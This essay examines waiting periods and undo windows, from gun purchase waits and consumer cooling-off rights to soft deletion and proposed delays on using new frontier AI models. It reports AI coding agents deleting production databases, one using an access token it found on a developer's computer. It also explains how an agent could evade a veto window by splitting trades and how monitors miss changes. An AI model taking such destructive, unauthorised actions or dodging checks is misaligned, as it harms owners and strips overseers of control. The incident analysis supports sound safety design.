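Most studies estimate the effect of having a waiting period, not the effect of its length. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* compares suicides in Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015, with those in a mix of eight states that kept their waits, including Illinois, where the wait for a handgun is three days, and Hawaii, where it is 14. The result can help show whether 48 hours is better than no wait, but not whether a week is better than 48 hours. Edwards and colleagues also used changes in the length of delays, but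 their main estimate is for having any delay.

If waiting periods work because impulses pass, the extra benefit of each day should shrink. Suppose impulses last one day on average and, like the errors in the cost model, are equally likely to end in any hour. After three days 95 percent will have passed, and after seven days 99.9 percent. A seven-day wait would then prevent hardly any more deaths than a three-day one, while more than doubling the delay for everyone else. If impulses last five days on average, the length matters more:

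| Wait | Impulses passed, one-day average | Impulses passed, five-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 18% |
| 3 days | 95% | 45% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 75% |
| 14 days | Almost all | 94% |

Researchers could hardly distinguish these two cases with existing data. Suppose a wait long enough to outlast every impulse would reduce gun suicides by 10 percent. With the five-day average, a three-day wait would reduce them by 4.5 percent and a seven-day wait by 7.5 percent. That difference of three percentage points is small compared with the 15-point range for waiting periods as a whole in *State Policies Regulating Firearms*. The states with the longest waits, such as California and Hawaii, also have many other gun laws, so comparing them with three-day states would not isolate the effect of the wait's length.

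Some crises outlast the longest of these waits. Garen Wintemute and colleagues reported in 1999 that people who bought a handgun in California in 1991, when the state made buyers wait 15 days, had a much higher suicide rate than the general population soon after they collected it. A longer wait might have helped a few of them, but people whose distress lasts for months need other help.

### People who need a gun quickly

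For most buyers, the burden of a waiting period is a second trip to the shop, but for a few it may be much greater. Murphy and colleagues describe a woman in Maine whose stalker had come onto her property. The local police suggested she buy a gun, and she passed the background check instantly. The 72-hour wait ended while the shop was closed for two days, so she could not collect the gun until the following Tuesday. As with safes and office alarms, opening hours made the real delay longer than the official one.

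Hadah values the 3,000 lives at $41 billion a year. If Americans buy about 15 million guns a year, that comes to roughly $2,700 per purchase, so a nationwide wait would do more harm than good only if it cost the average buyer more than that. If waiting periods reduce gun suicides by only 2 percent, they would prevent about 530 deaths a year, and the break-even cost drops to about $480 per purchase. That is still a lot for a second trip to a shop, but the 2 percent estimate is not clearly different from zero. The calculation also leaves out homicides, both those a wait prevents and any it causes by leaving a victim unarmed.

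A wait affects a hunter adding to a collection differently from someone in immediate danger, and an average doesn't show this. Minnesota lets the police waive the wait for a buyer under threat, and Florida exempts people with a licence to carry a concealed weapon. Maine does neither. The cost model supports a separate route for emergencies as long as the people who most need to wait cannot easily use it. A police officer who has heard about a stalker is well placed to judge, but an abuser could also use an exemption open to anyone who claims to be in danger.

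### The courts since 2025

Waiting periods are in force in some states and blocked or disputed in others. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 test, a court first asks whether the Second Amendment's words, which protect a right to "keep and bear Arms", cover the restricted conduct. If they do, the government has to show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Evidence that a law saves lives does not decide either question.

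In 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Ortega v. Grisham* that New Mexico's seven-day wait was unconstitutional, reasoning that the law kept people from possessing a gun for a fixed period and had no historical parallel. In April 2026 the First Circuit, another appeals court, decided that Maine's 72-hour wait was probably constitutional, because the law regulates the time before a person has a gun to keep or carry. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026) quotes the court's description of the wait as a "modest delay" no longer than federal law already allows for a background check. The court therefore considered the length of the wait only in comparison with another legal deadline.

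The Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case on 19 October 2026 and gave no reason. Maine's law remains in force while the lawsuit continues in a lower court, according to Newsradio WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026). New Mexico kept enforcing its law against everyone except the people who had sued. In November it agreed to a court order ending enforcement statewide, according to a Second Amendment Foundation statement in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026).

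Three-day laws are also being challenged. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, and in August 2026 its lawyers tried to distinguish its three-day wait from New Mexico's seven-day one. One of them argued that if the Constitution allows three days for a background check, it must also allow three days for cooling off, according to *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court* (Knighton, 2026). Knighton, who writes for a gun-rights site, doubts that the difference in length matters under *Ortega*.

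Soule (2026) reports in *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers* that Florida's attorney general has sided with the people challenging the state's three-day waiting period. As of early November, a federal judge had not let the state abandon the law, according to *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment* (Charles, 2026). A district court upheld Vermont's waiting period law in 2024, and an appeals court heard arguments in the case in April 2026.

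### The right to cancel a purchase

A rule that the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1972 generally lets people who buy from a door-to-door seller cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The rule is meant to protect them from high-pressure selling. Saturday counts as a business day, so someone who buys a vacuum cleaner on a Friday evening has until midnight on Tuesday. The seller has to tell buyers about this right and give them a cancellation form.

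The commission's three business days matched the time Congress had given borrowers in 1968 to cancel certain loans secured on their homes. This suggests that the commission chose a familiar number, as blockchain projects did when they copied a two-day timelock, rather than basing it on how long a sales pitch influences a buyer.

The European Union gives consumers 14 days to cancel doorstep and distance purchases, including online ones. Earlier directives set minimums of seven days for doorstep sales and seven working days for distance sales, and countries could allow longer. According to the 2011 directive that replaced them, the differences caused legal uncertainty and made compliance expensive for traders. That is a good reason to have the same period everywhere, but it does not explain the choice of 14 days.

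The European right also gives people who shop online time to inspect what they bought. Someone who orders a coat cannot try it on first, so the 14 days start when it arrives. The buyer needs that time to look at the coat rather than to calm down. An American who buys at the door has usually seen the product, and the three days start with the sale.

Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses that have to offer a cooling-off period and found that their customers rarely cancelled. He calls the result "illusory consumer protection" in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014). The survey relies on sellers' reports, and a low cancellation rate could also mean that most buyers were happy. The right to cancel might even deter the worst sales tactics without anyone using it. But the finding gives little support to the idea that giving buyers three days and a form saves many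 of them from purchases they regret.

People do use a right to cancel when they have a clear reason and an easy way to do it. Zalando, a large German online clothes shop, has reported that customers send back about half of what they order. Its return policy is more generous than the law requires, so the figure does not measure the effect of the legal 14 days. Customers easily notice when a shoe doesn't fit, and they already expected when ordering that they might return some items.

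### Why doing nothing matters

A right to cancel is a veto window, so a buyer who does nothing keeps the purchase. A waiting period for a gun works like an approval hold in which the buyer gives the approval by returning to the shop to collect the gun. Buyers who have changed their minds, lost interest or forgotten all end up without a gun.

Suppose 1,000 people buy something and 100 of them regret it within three days. If only one in 10 of them cancels, a right to cancel undoes 10 bad purchases. If buyers instead had to confirm each purchase on the third day, all 100 could avoid theirs by doing nothing. But if 5 percent of the other 900 forgot to confirm, 45 people would miss out on something they still wanted. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if bad purchases do enough harm to outweigh those losses and everyone else's wait.

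A compulsory wait does not by itself change the default. Under the American rule for home loans, a lender generally cannot pay out a covered loan until the borrower's three days to cancel have passed. This spares the borrower from having to return money already spent, but the loan still goes ahead unless the borrower cancels.

As with bank payments, the choice also depends on what a person can undo. A buyer can usually return a vacuum cleaner, but cancelling the sale of a gun cannot reverse a death. This difference justifies a compulsory wait for guns, even if the same people would find one absurd for household goods. It also makes the evidence hard to compare, because Sovern counted cancellations, the gun studies estimated deaths, and neither tested both designs on the same decision.

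### Machines and their operators

A program has no anger that fades with time, so if it decides to delete a customer's records and then waits three days with no new information, it will normally reach the same decision again. The gun studies therefore provide no evidence about how long a program should wait before acting on its own decision.

The person who gave the machine its instructions may reconsider, however. An operator might order the deletion in anger after an argument with the customer, or under pressure late at night, and regret it the next morning. Software companies already allow for this with undo windows and delayed deletion. Borrowing a gun law's three days for this purpose would be a mistake, because that period came largely from the time allowed for record checks. An operator deceived by a scammer may also be just as convinced after a week, because deception does not wear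 off the way anger does.

The buyer's second trip to the shop may have a useful equivalent in automated systems. A system could ask the operator to confirm a drastic instruction again at the end of the delay and cancel it if the operator didn't answer. A person would have to give the confirmation, since a program given the job would confirm every time. Operators who had to confirm hundreds of actions a day would probably start doing so without thinking, so the method suits rare actions that nobody can undo.

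An organisation that runs such a system could also learn more than the states have about how long a delay should be, because no state can assign waiting periods to its gun buyers at random. The organisation could randomly assign waits of, say, one hour or one day to similar instructions, then compare how many the operators withdrew and what losses each delay caused.

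## Undo windows and delayed deletion

Software can often give people time to change their minds without making them wait. It can show an action as done but hold it back for a few seconds, as Gmail does with "Undo Send". It can also let the action take effect at once but postpone the irreversible part. For example, a deleted file disappears from its folder immediately, while a copy stays on the company's disks for weeks.

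The lengths below come from Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) and Google's guide for engineers, *Data Integrity*. Railway hosts websites and databases.

| Action | What happens at once | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a Gmail message | The sender sees "Message sent" | 5 to 30 seconds (default 5) |
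| Delete a storage volume at Railway | The volume joins a queue for deletion | 48 hours |
| Delete a file in Google Cloud Storage | The file becomes unreadable | Up to 90 days (default 7) |
| Delete an encryption key at AWS | The key stops working | 7 to 30 days (default 30) |
| Delete a Gmail message | The message moves to the trash | 30 days |

### Seconds for a message

Gmail's five-second window for undoing a sent email began as a guess. Michael Leggett, a designer at Google, wanted a way to take back emails after he sent one to the wrong Larry. In *New in Labs*, Leggett (2009) gave his "theory" that five seconds would be enough to catch most of the emails people regret. Internet News' *Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* says this came from testing, but Leggett's post contains no figures.

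Leggett mentioned that senders sometimes notice a missing attachment immediately and sometimes regret an email the next morning. Suppose that half of the mistakes people notice quickly are noticed within five seconds, and the rest follow the exponential pattern of the cost model. A 10-second hold would then catch 75 percent of them and a 30-second hold 98 percent. Neither would help with regret that comes the next morning. An overnight hold might, but few people want all their email to arrive a day late. Google tried a different approach to late-night messages with Gmail Goggles, which by default ran late on weekend nights to stop people from sending email while drunk.

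According to Internet News, a longer hold could irritate people because most messages are fine. The sender can carry on working, so the delay mainly affects the recipient. Half a minute makes no difference to a monthly report, but it is awkward when the recipient is on the phone waiting for a document. If the sender closes the browser during the hold, Gmail still sends the message, as expected of a veto window.

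Deleting a message after it is sent is a poor substitute for holding it back. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* found that views of a tweet peaked 72 seconds after posting, on average, and that a typical tweet had received half of its views after about 80 minutes. If an author deletes a tweet after an hour, much of its audience has already seen it. A 30-second hold would let the author correct a mistake before anyone had read it.

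### Weeks for a missing file

Someone who deletes the wrong file may not find out until they next need it. Many companies therefore use soft deletion, in which a program marks data as deleted and hides it from users, but authorised staff can still restore it. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common lengths for this recovery period, the longest of which is about a million times Gmail's five seconds.

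Google sees little reason to go beyond 60 days, because the majority of account hijackings and problems with damaged or missing data are discovered by then. Hijackers often delete the owner's data before using the account to send spam. The 60-day period is better justified than most delays because it is based on experience of how long detection takes. But a majority could be 51 percent or 95 percent. If half of the problems were discovered within 60 days and the exponential pattern held, another 60 days would catch a further quarter of them, but if 95 percent were, it would catch less than 5 percent.

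How soon people detect a loss also depends on the kind of loss. They quickly notice an empty database, but days may pass before someone who can fix a gradual loss learns of it. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved small-scale deletion or corruption discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

One such loss affected Google Music, a service that stored people's songs. On 6 February 2012, Google first ran a new program to remove tracks that users had deleted. Nothing seemed wrong, so engineers let a second stage of the program delete the audio files too. On 6 March, a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. Two days later, the engineers discovered that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users.

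A 30-day window starting with the first run would have expired on 7 March, a day before the engineers knew the extent of the damage. A 45-day window would have left them two weeks to act. Google instead had to truck more than 5,000 backup tapes from storage, and it took until 13 March to restore 436,223 tracks. The program had deleted another 161,000 before Google could back them up. Most of those were shop-bought or promotional tracks, which Google still had, and it asked users' devices to upload the rest again.

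### Postponing only the irreversible step

Gmail has to delay the whole action, because an email can't be recalled once it has arrived. Deletion is easier to split: the file can disappear from the user's view immediately and be erased later, since freeing the disk space isn't urgent. In the Railway article *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab recommends putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

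Postponing only the irreversible step of a deletion keeps nearly all of the speed and allows a much longer wait, which gives owners more time to notice a mistake. Suppose that 1 percent of deletions are mistakes, losing the data does $10,000 of damage, and owners take 10 days on average to notice. Under the cost model, if storage is the only cost of waiting, the best window is 50 days at $2 a month, 27 days at $20 a month and four days at $200 a month. If the owner instead had to wait for the deletion to take effect, and this held up work worth more than $10 a day, the best delay would be zero.

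### Encryption keys

An AWS customer can lose a whole archive by deleting one encryption key, because nobody can read the data without the key. AWS requires a wait of at least seven days before a key is deleted because deletion is "destructive and potentially dangerous". That reason doesn't explain why the wait ranges from seven to 30 days.

The key stops working as soon as the customer schedules its deletion. If a program still needs the key, its request fails, and the customer can set up an alarm that reports the attempt. The customer can then cancel the deletion and recover the key. Disabling the key at the start of the wait makes a mistaken deletion easier to notice than if the key kept working until the last day.

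The test finds only programs that try to use the key during the wait. A program that uses the key once a month has about a 23 percent chance of doing so in a seven-day wait, and will almost certainly do so in a 30-day wait. For a program that uses it once a year, the chance in 30 days is 8 percent. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a setting that an organisation relying on monthly jobs can use to stop its staff from choosing too short a wait.

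The alarm misses some uses of a key. In one type of encryption, anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the matching private key can unlock it. People who have downloaded the public key can keep using it without contacting AWS, so they get no warning that the private key is about to be deleted. After the deletion, nobody can read their messages. AWS recommends disabling a key instead of deleting it if there is any doubt, since a customer can switch a disabled key back on at any time.

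### Two databases that AI agents deleted

In two incidents in early 2026, AI agents deleted databases that businesses were using. On the night of 26 February, Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs code, deleted the database of an online course platform, including two and a half years of homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata).

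Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a list of what already exists. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The list was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then pointed it to a copy of the old files. The agent loaded the old list, which included the real platform, and used Terraform to destroy everything on the list.

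Grigorev soon saw that the site was down, but the daily backups had disappeared from the account along with the database. He moved to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he knew the data might be gone for good.

In the second incident, on 24 April, an agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the database of PocketOS, whose software many car rental companies need to do business. This took nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. It found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The last backup available to PocketOS was three months old.

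More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, according to a complaint recorded by the AI Incident Database. Railway then recovered all of it. The company probably used its off-site disaster backups, though Abdelwahab does not say so directly.

In both incidents, the deletion also removed the backups the owner could see, and the owner got the data back only because the provider could still recover a copy. Google warns that keeping copies of a database in several places doesn't prevent this, because a mistaken deletion usually spreads to every copy before anyone can stop it. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works. He also runs every destructive command himself, which is safer but loses some of the speed that made the agent useful.

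### A window with a gap

Railway already had a 48-hour window when PocketOS lost its database, but the window covered only deletions made on Railway's website. The agent had used the API, the interface programs use to send commands, and Railway carried out deletions made that way immediately.

Eleven days earlier, a person had run into the same problem. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and did not mention the disaster copies that Abdelwahab says the company keeps for all customers. Those copies may not have been usable in that case, but the different replies suggest that customers should not count on a copy that only the provider can restore.

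After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to deletions made through the API. On 5 May, another customer accidentally deleted a volume and asked for help a few minutes later. According to an automatic reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026), the customer could restore the volume using a link in their email.

Google's worst sudden data losses came from developers working on deletion programs without knowing the existing code well. Because new code can bypass an old safeguard, Google recommends building soft deletion into the storage system, where this is less likely to happen. The window in Google Cloud Storage works this way and covers overwritten files as well as deleted ones. But customers can turn it off, so an agent with enough permissions presumably could too. Blockchain timelocks avoid this weakness by also delaying changes to the delay.

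Railway does not explain why it chose 48 hours. That is usually long enough to notice a missing database that takes a website down, but 24 April was a Friday, so the window would have closed on Sunday. A company that was shut for the weekend might have discovered the loss on Monday, too late to undo it. Customers who schedule backups are protected for longer, since Railway's *Backups* lists retention times of six days for daily copies, 27 for weekly ones and 89 for monthly ones. Railway has also begun to delay the deletion of backups, so a single command no longer makes them unavailable immediately.

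### The cost of keeping deleted data

People sometimes have good reasons to want their data gone, but while it is only soft-deleted, support staff can restore it and lawyers may be able to obtain it for a lawsuit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies, in many circumstances, to erase personal data "without undue delay" when someone asks. Companies normally have a month to tell the person what they have done, or up to three for difficult requests. The law does not set a length for recovery windows, but a company would find it much harder to defend a year than a few weeks.

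Google Cloud's deletion process includes a recovery period of up to 30 days. Removing data from active systems usually takes about two months, and Google promises to finish within about 180 days, including backups. Most of that time is spent waiting for routine clean-up and for old backups to expire, rather than being a deliberate delay. Google can also destroy the encryption key, which makes every copy that depends on it unreadable. Deletion becomes irreversible once the key is gone, even if the disks still hold the encrypted data.

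Erasure duties can also make it harder to respond to an accident. When Google Music's engineers switched off the program that was deleting the wrong songs, they also delayed the deletions that users had asked for. This put them under pressure to restart the program before they had found the bug.

Storage limits matter most for systems that create and discard a lot of data. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes security software for AI assistants that keeps recent actions in memory so that a user can reverse them. By default, this record can take up half of the computer's memory. Because the limit is on space instead of time, a busy assistant could fill the record in an hour, while a quiet one would take days. The time a user has to reverse an action can therefore shrink without anyone deciding to shorten it, as with Arbitrum's challenge period.

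Delayed deletion can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault to Railway because deleted volumes still appeared in a list. The deletions had worked, but meirelon thought they had failed and kept repeating the commands. Railway could avoid this by hiding deleted volumes, as Google hides soft-deleted files, but a customer who had deleted the wrong volume might then find it harder to see that it was still recoverable.

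## Waiting periods for AI systems

The AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. Some newer designs make agents wait before their riskiest actions. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a much longer wait of 14 days between training a powerful new model and using it to help build later ones.

### Holding a single action

PunkGo, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Right to History*, is a program that checks and records what AI agents do on their owner's computer. The owner writes rules about which actions need approval, such as changes to certain files. When an agent requests one of these actions, PunkGo logs the request and holds it, while the agent can continue with other work. If the owner has set a time limit and doesn't answer within it, PunkGo refuses the request, as in any approval hold.

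Zhang leaves the time limit as an optional setting, but gives more justification for the charge on unapproved requests. Each agent has a budget, and if the owner refuses a request or doesn't answer, the agent loses 20 percent of what the complete action would have used. Without this charge, an agent could flood the owner with requests and lose nothing. Zhang chose 20 percent because the steps before a decision use about 15 to 25 percent of the resources that a complete action needs. LangGraph and OpenAI's software kit, two tools for building agents, can also pause for approval. Zhang compares them with PunkGo on whether they charge for requests and keep a tamper-evident record, but not on how long they wait.

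An action that made sense when a long hold began may be wrong by the time it ends. PunkGo partly deals with this by checking again, after the owner approves, that the agent still has permission, but it doesn't check whether the action is still a good idea.

PunkGo also does not carry out actions itself. The agent changes files or runs commands and submits the result, so the hold prevents harm only if the agent waits for an answer before acting or something else forces it to wait. Blockchain timelocks don't have this problem because the code that imposes the delay also controls the money.

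### A race to cancel a trade

In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), Alice lets an AI agent trade up to $50,000 on a blockchain for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait through a veto window of 64 blocks after the agent submits it, or about 13 minutes at 12 seconds a block. Alice can revoke the agent's authority at any time, but the revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final.

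Suppose the agent submits a $50,000 trade just as Alice learns that someone may have tampered with it. Whether she can stop the trade depends on when she sends the revocation:

| Alice revokes at | Revocation final at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (1 minute) | Block 25 | She stops the trade |
| Block 43 (8.6 minutes) | Block 63 | She stops it with one block to spare |
| Block 50 (10 minutes) | Block 70 | The trade may go through first |

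Alice therefore has less than nine of the 13 minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do. Under Schwartau's rule, P > D + R, the delay must be longer than the time to notice plus the time to revoke, with a margin in case either takes longer than usual.

The paper's rule requires only that the delay exceed the time a revocation takes to become final, with some margin. A 25-block delay would satisfy the rule but leave Alice less than a minute to act. In the proof of the rule, a revocation sent at any point during the delay counts as safe, but the example of block 50 contradicts this. Ramil and colleagues chose 64 blocks because that is longer than 20, but they do not explain why they preferred it to 40 or 100.

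The margin matters because the network can be slow. If a revocation took 40 blocks, Alice would have less than five minutes to react. Faster blocks would shorten both the delay and the revocation, but not the time Alice needs to think. If she were asleep for eight hours, the delay would have to last more than 2,400 blocks. A 13-minute delay makes sense mainly if a program can revoke the agent's authority for her.

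The agent could also avoid the wait by splitting $50,000 into five trades of exactly $10,000.

### More actions, no more attention

Because agents work quickly, waiting periods can take up most of the time a job needs. If an agent could finish a job in 10 minutes, but ten of its steps each had to wait 13 minutes in sequence, the job would take 2 hours and 20 minutes. Someone doing the same work by hand over a week would hardly notice the waits. Delaying only the last, irreversible step would remove most of the delay, as it does for deleted files.

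Agents also produce more decisions than people can review. PunkGo can record about 400 actions a second, and it takes only about 3 milliseconds to hold and then approve an action, so nearly all of the wait is the time a person takes to answer. Zhang expects a personal agent to take hundreds of actions a day, or at most a few thousand. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 5 percent need 30 seconds of review each, its owner would have 25 minutes of approvals a day. A company with 100 such agents would need about 42 hours of review a day, or more than five full-time employees.

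A longer delay does not help if requests keep arriving faster than people can review them. Suppose one reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour and agents send 150. After four hours the backlog is 120 requests, so a new request waits an hour for review. If actions go ahead after an hour unless someone objects, from then on they will start before anyone has reviewed them. Doubling the window to two hours only postpones this until the eighth hour. Under an approval hold like PunkGo's, the same backlog would block good actions instead.

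Automated monitors can look at every action, and they can do it in seconds or minutes. In the cost model's worked example, people took 12 hours on average to catch an error, and the best delay was 25 hours. Suppose a monitor catches some of the errors in six minutes on average, and people still take 12 hours to catch the others:

| Errors the monitor can catch | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 25 hours |
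| 50% | 17 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| All | 41 minutes |

A fast monitor that misses half of the errors shortens the best delay by only a third, because waiting for people to find the rest is still worthwhile. Once the monitor catches about 90 percent, too few errors remain to justify the wait. An organisation therefore needs to know how many errors its monitor misses before it shortens a delay, and it can infer little about this from the monitor's speed.

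Some monitors are also slow because they have to watch an agent for a while before they can detect a change. In Ramil and colleagues' example, the agent's response times are normally about 200 milliseconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if they differ from that by more than 45 milliseconds over a 30-day period. According to the paper, a longer period delays detection, while a shorter one causes more false alarms.

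Suppose a monitor uses the average over the past 30 days, and an attacker replaces the agent's model with one that is 80 milliseconds slower. The average would take almost 17 days to rise by 45 milliseconds, the limit that triggers an alarm, and a 13-minute delay would not stop any of the trades made before then. That limit is three standard deviations. If a healthy agent's readings followed a bell curve, they would exceed it by chance about 27 times in 10,000. With 1,000 agents each checked once a day, somebody would have to investigate two or three false alarms a day.

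### Waiting to use a new model

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could accelerate, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal speed limit on this process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

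According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can still use the model for safety and security work.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei justifies the 14-day wait by saying that even a limited wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and the company may lengthen it over time. That reasoning supports having some wait, but it would support three days or 30 equally well. The passage that proposes 60 to 90 days explains the danger of uncontrolled self-improvement, but not why the wait should be that length.

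The 14-day commitment doesn't name anything Anthropic must check before the wait ends. Amodei separately proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and that outsiders test these models. Companies could do some of this work during the wait. But Amodei mainly presents the wait as a brake, comparing it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, so the wait can work even if nobody discovers anything during it.

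In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (November 2026) suggests that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed period after that, the company could use the version only for safety testing. The period would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that are harder to find in a short test. Some may appear only when many copies work together or when a model works on one task for a long time. If a fault takes 30 days of continuous work to appear, a 14-day test will miss it unless the testers can speed up the work.

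This gives a reason for the length to grow, though not for starting at 10 days rather than 20. The proposal also deals with two problems that other delays have run into:

- A company could avoid a wait by improving its model in small steps, each too minor to count as a much stronger model. The proposal therefore compares a new version with the last one that completed its wait. If the limit were a 10 percent improvement, two steps of 8 percent would exceed it.
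- In an emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage, the auditor could release one named version early, but only to respond to that incident.

### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which the model learns from a very large dataset, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. Unlike with the 14 days, somebody can check before this delay ends whether it has achieved its purpose.

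The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is slightly too low.

Delaying a pretraining run gains little time because other research continues. Suppose a dangerous capability requires a new model that takes 12 weeks to pretrain and a further training method that takes researchers 20 weeks to develop. If work on both starts together, pretraining finishes eight weeks before the method is ready, so starting it six weeks late doesn't postpone the capability. If pretraining took 18 weeks, it would finish only two weeks before the method, and the same delay would postpone the capability by four weeks. The later run can also use what researchers learned during the delay, which makes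 up for some of the lost time.

The 14-day wait may have a larger effect because Anthropic would repeat it for each new frontier model. Research continues with the previous model during each wait, so the loss depends on how much better the new one is. If research with the old model is 80 percent as fast as it would be with the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by 2.8 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the delay is seven days. These delays add up, and each also postpones later models that would have sped up research further. The wait therefore acts as a speed limit that slows progress most when models are improving fastest.

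In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives median estimates for two earlier milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait for each new model | AI research automated | White-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
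|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

These estimates all come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland says the figures for 60 to 90 days are very uncertain. They are also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland considers a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might use many smaller improvements without waiting.

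### Whether 14 days is too short

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day wait is far too short. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a loss of control, and all progress stops during each wait, the waits gain 84 days in total, a calculation Häggström regards as optimistic. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows for research with the previous model, is less than half as long. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

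According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. They calculate that a 60-day wait gains only about four months, and that it gains less time per day of waiting than a 14-day wait does. If that trend continued, gaining a full year would take a wait of more than 174 days for each model.

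Lifland supports the waiting periods but wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. It would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. It still sees some value in a 14-day wait, partly because Anthropic would get practice using this kind of limit.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone the technology's benefits. In the September essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any delay to medical research can harm patients in this way, although a 14-day wait would postpone a cure by far less than a pause of several years.

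Competition is the more immediate argument for a short wait. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a long time because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A company with a three-month lead would seem to lose almost half of it in six weeks. According to a Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg, pressure from investors and competitors explains the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. A law would remove part of this problem by making American competitors wait too, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

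The AI Futures Project's estimate weakens both this argument and the case for the six-week delay. If starting pretraining six weeks later postpones new capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic also loses very little of its lead. The delay could still be worthwhile because it gives Anthropic time to protect the next model from theft before it exists. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. How much safer they make the model depends on what they finish by January, which the estimate does not measure.
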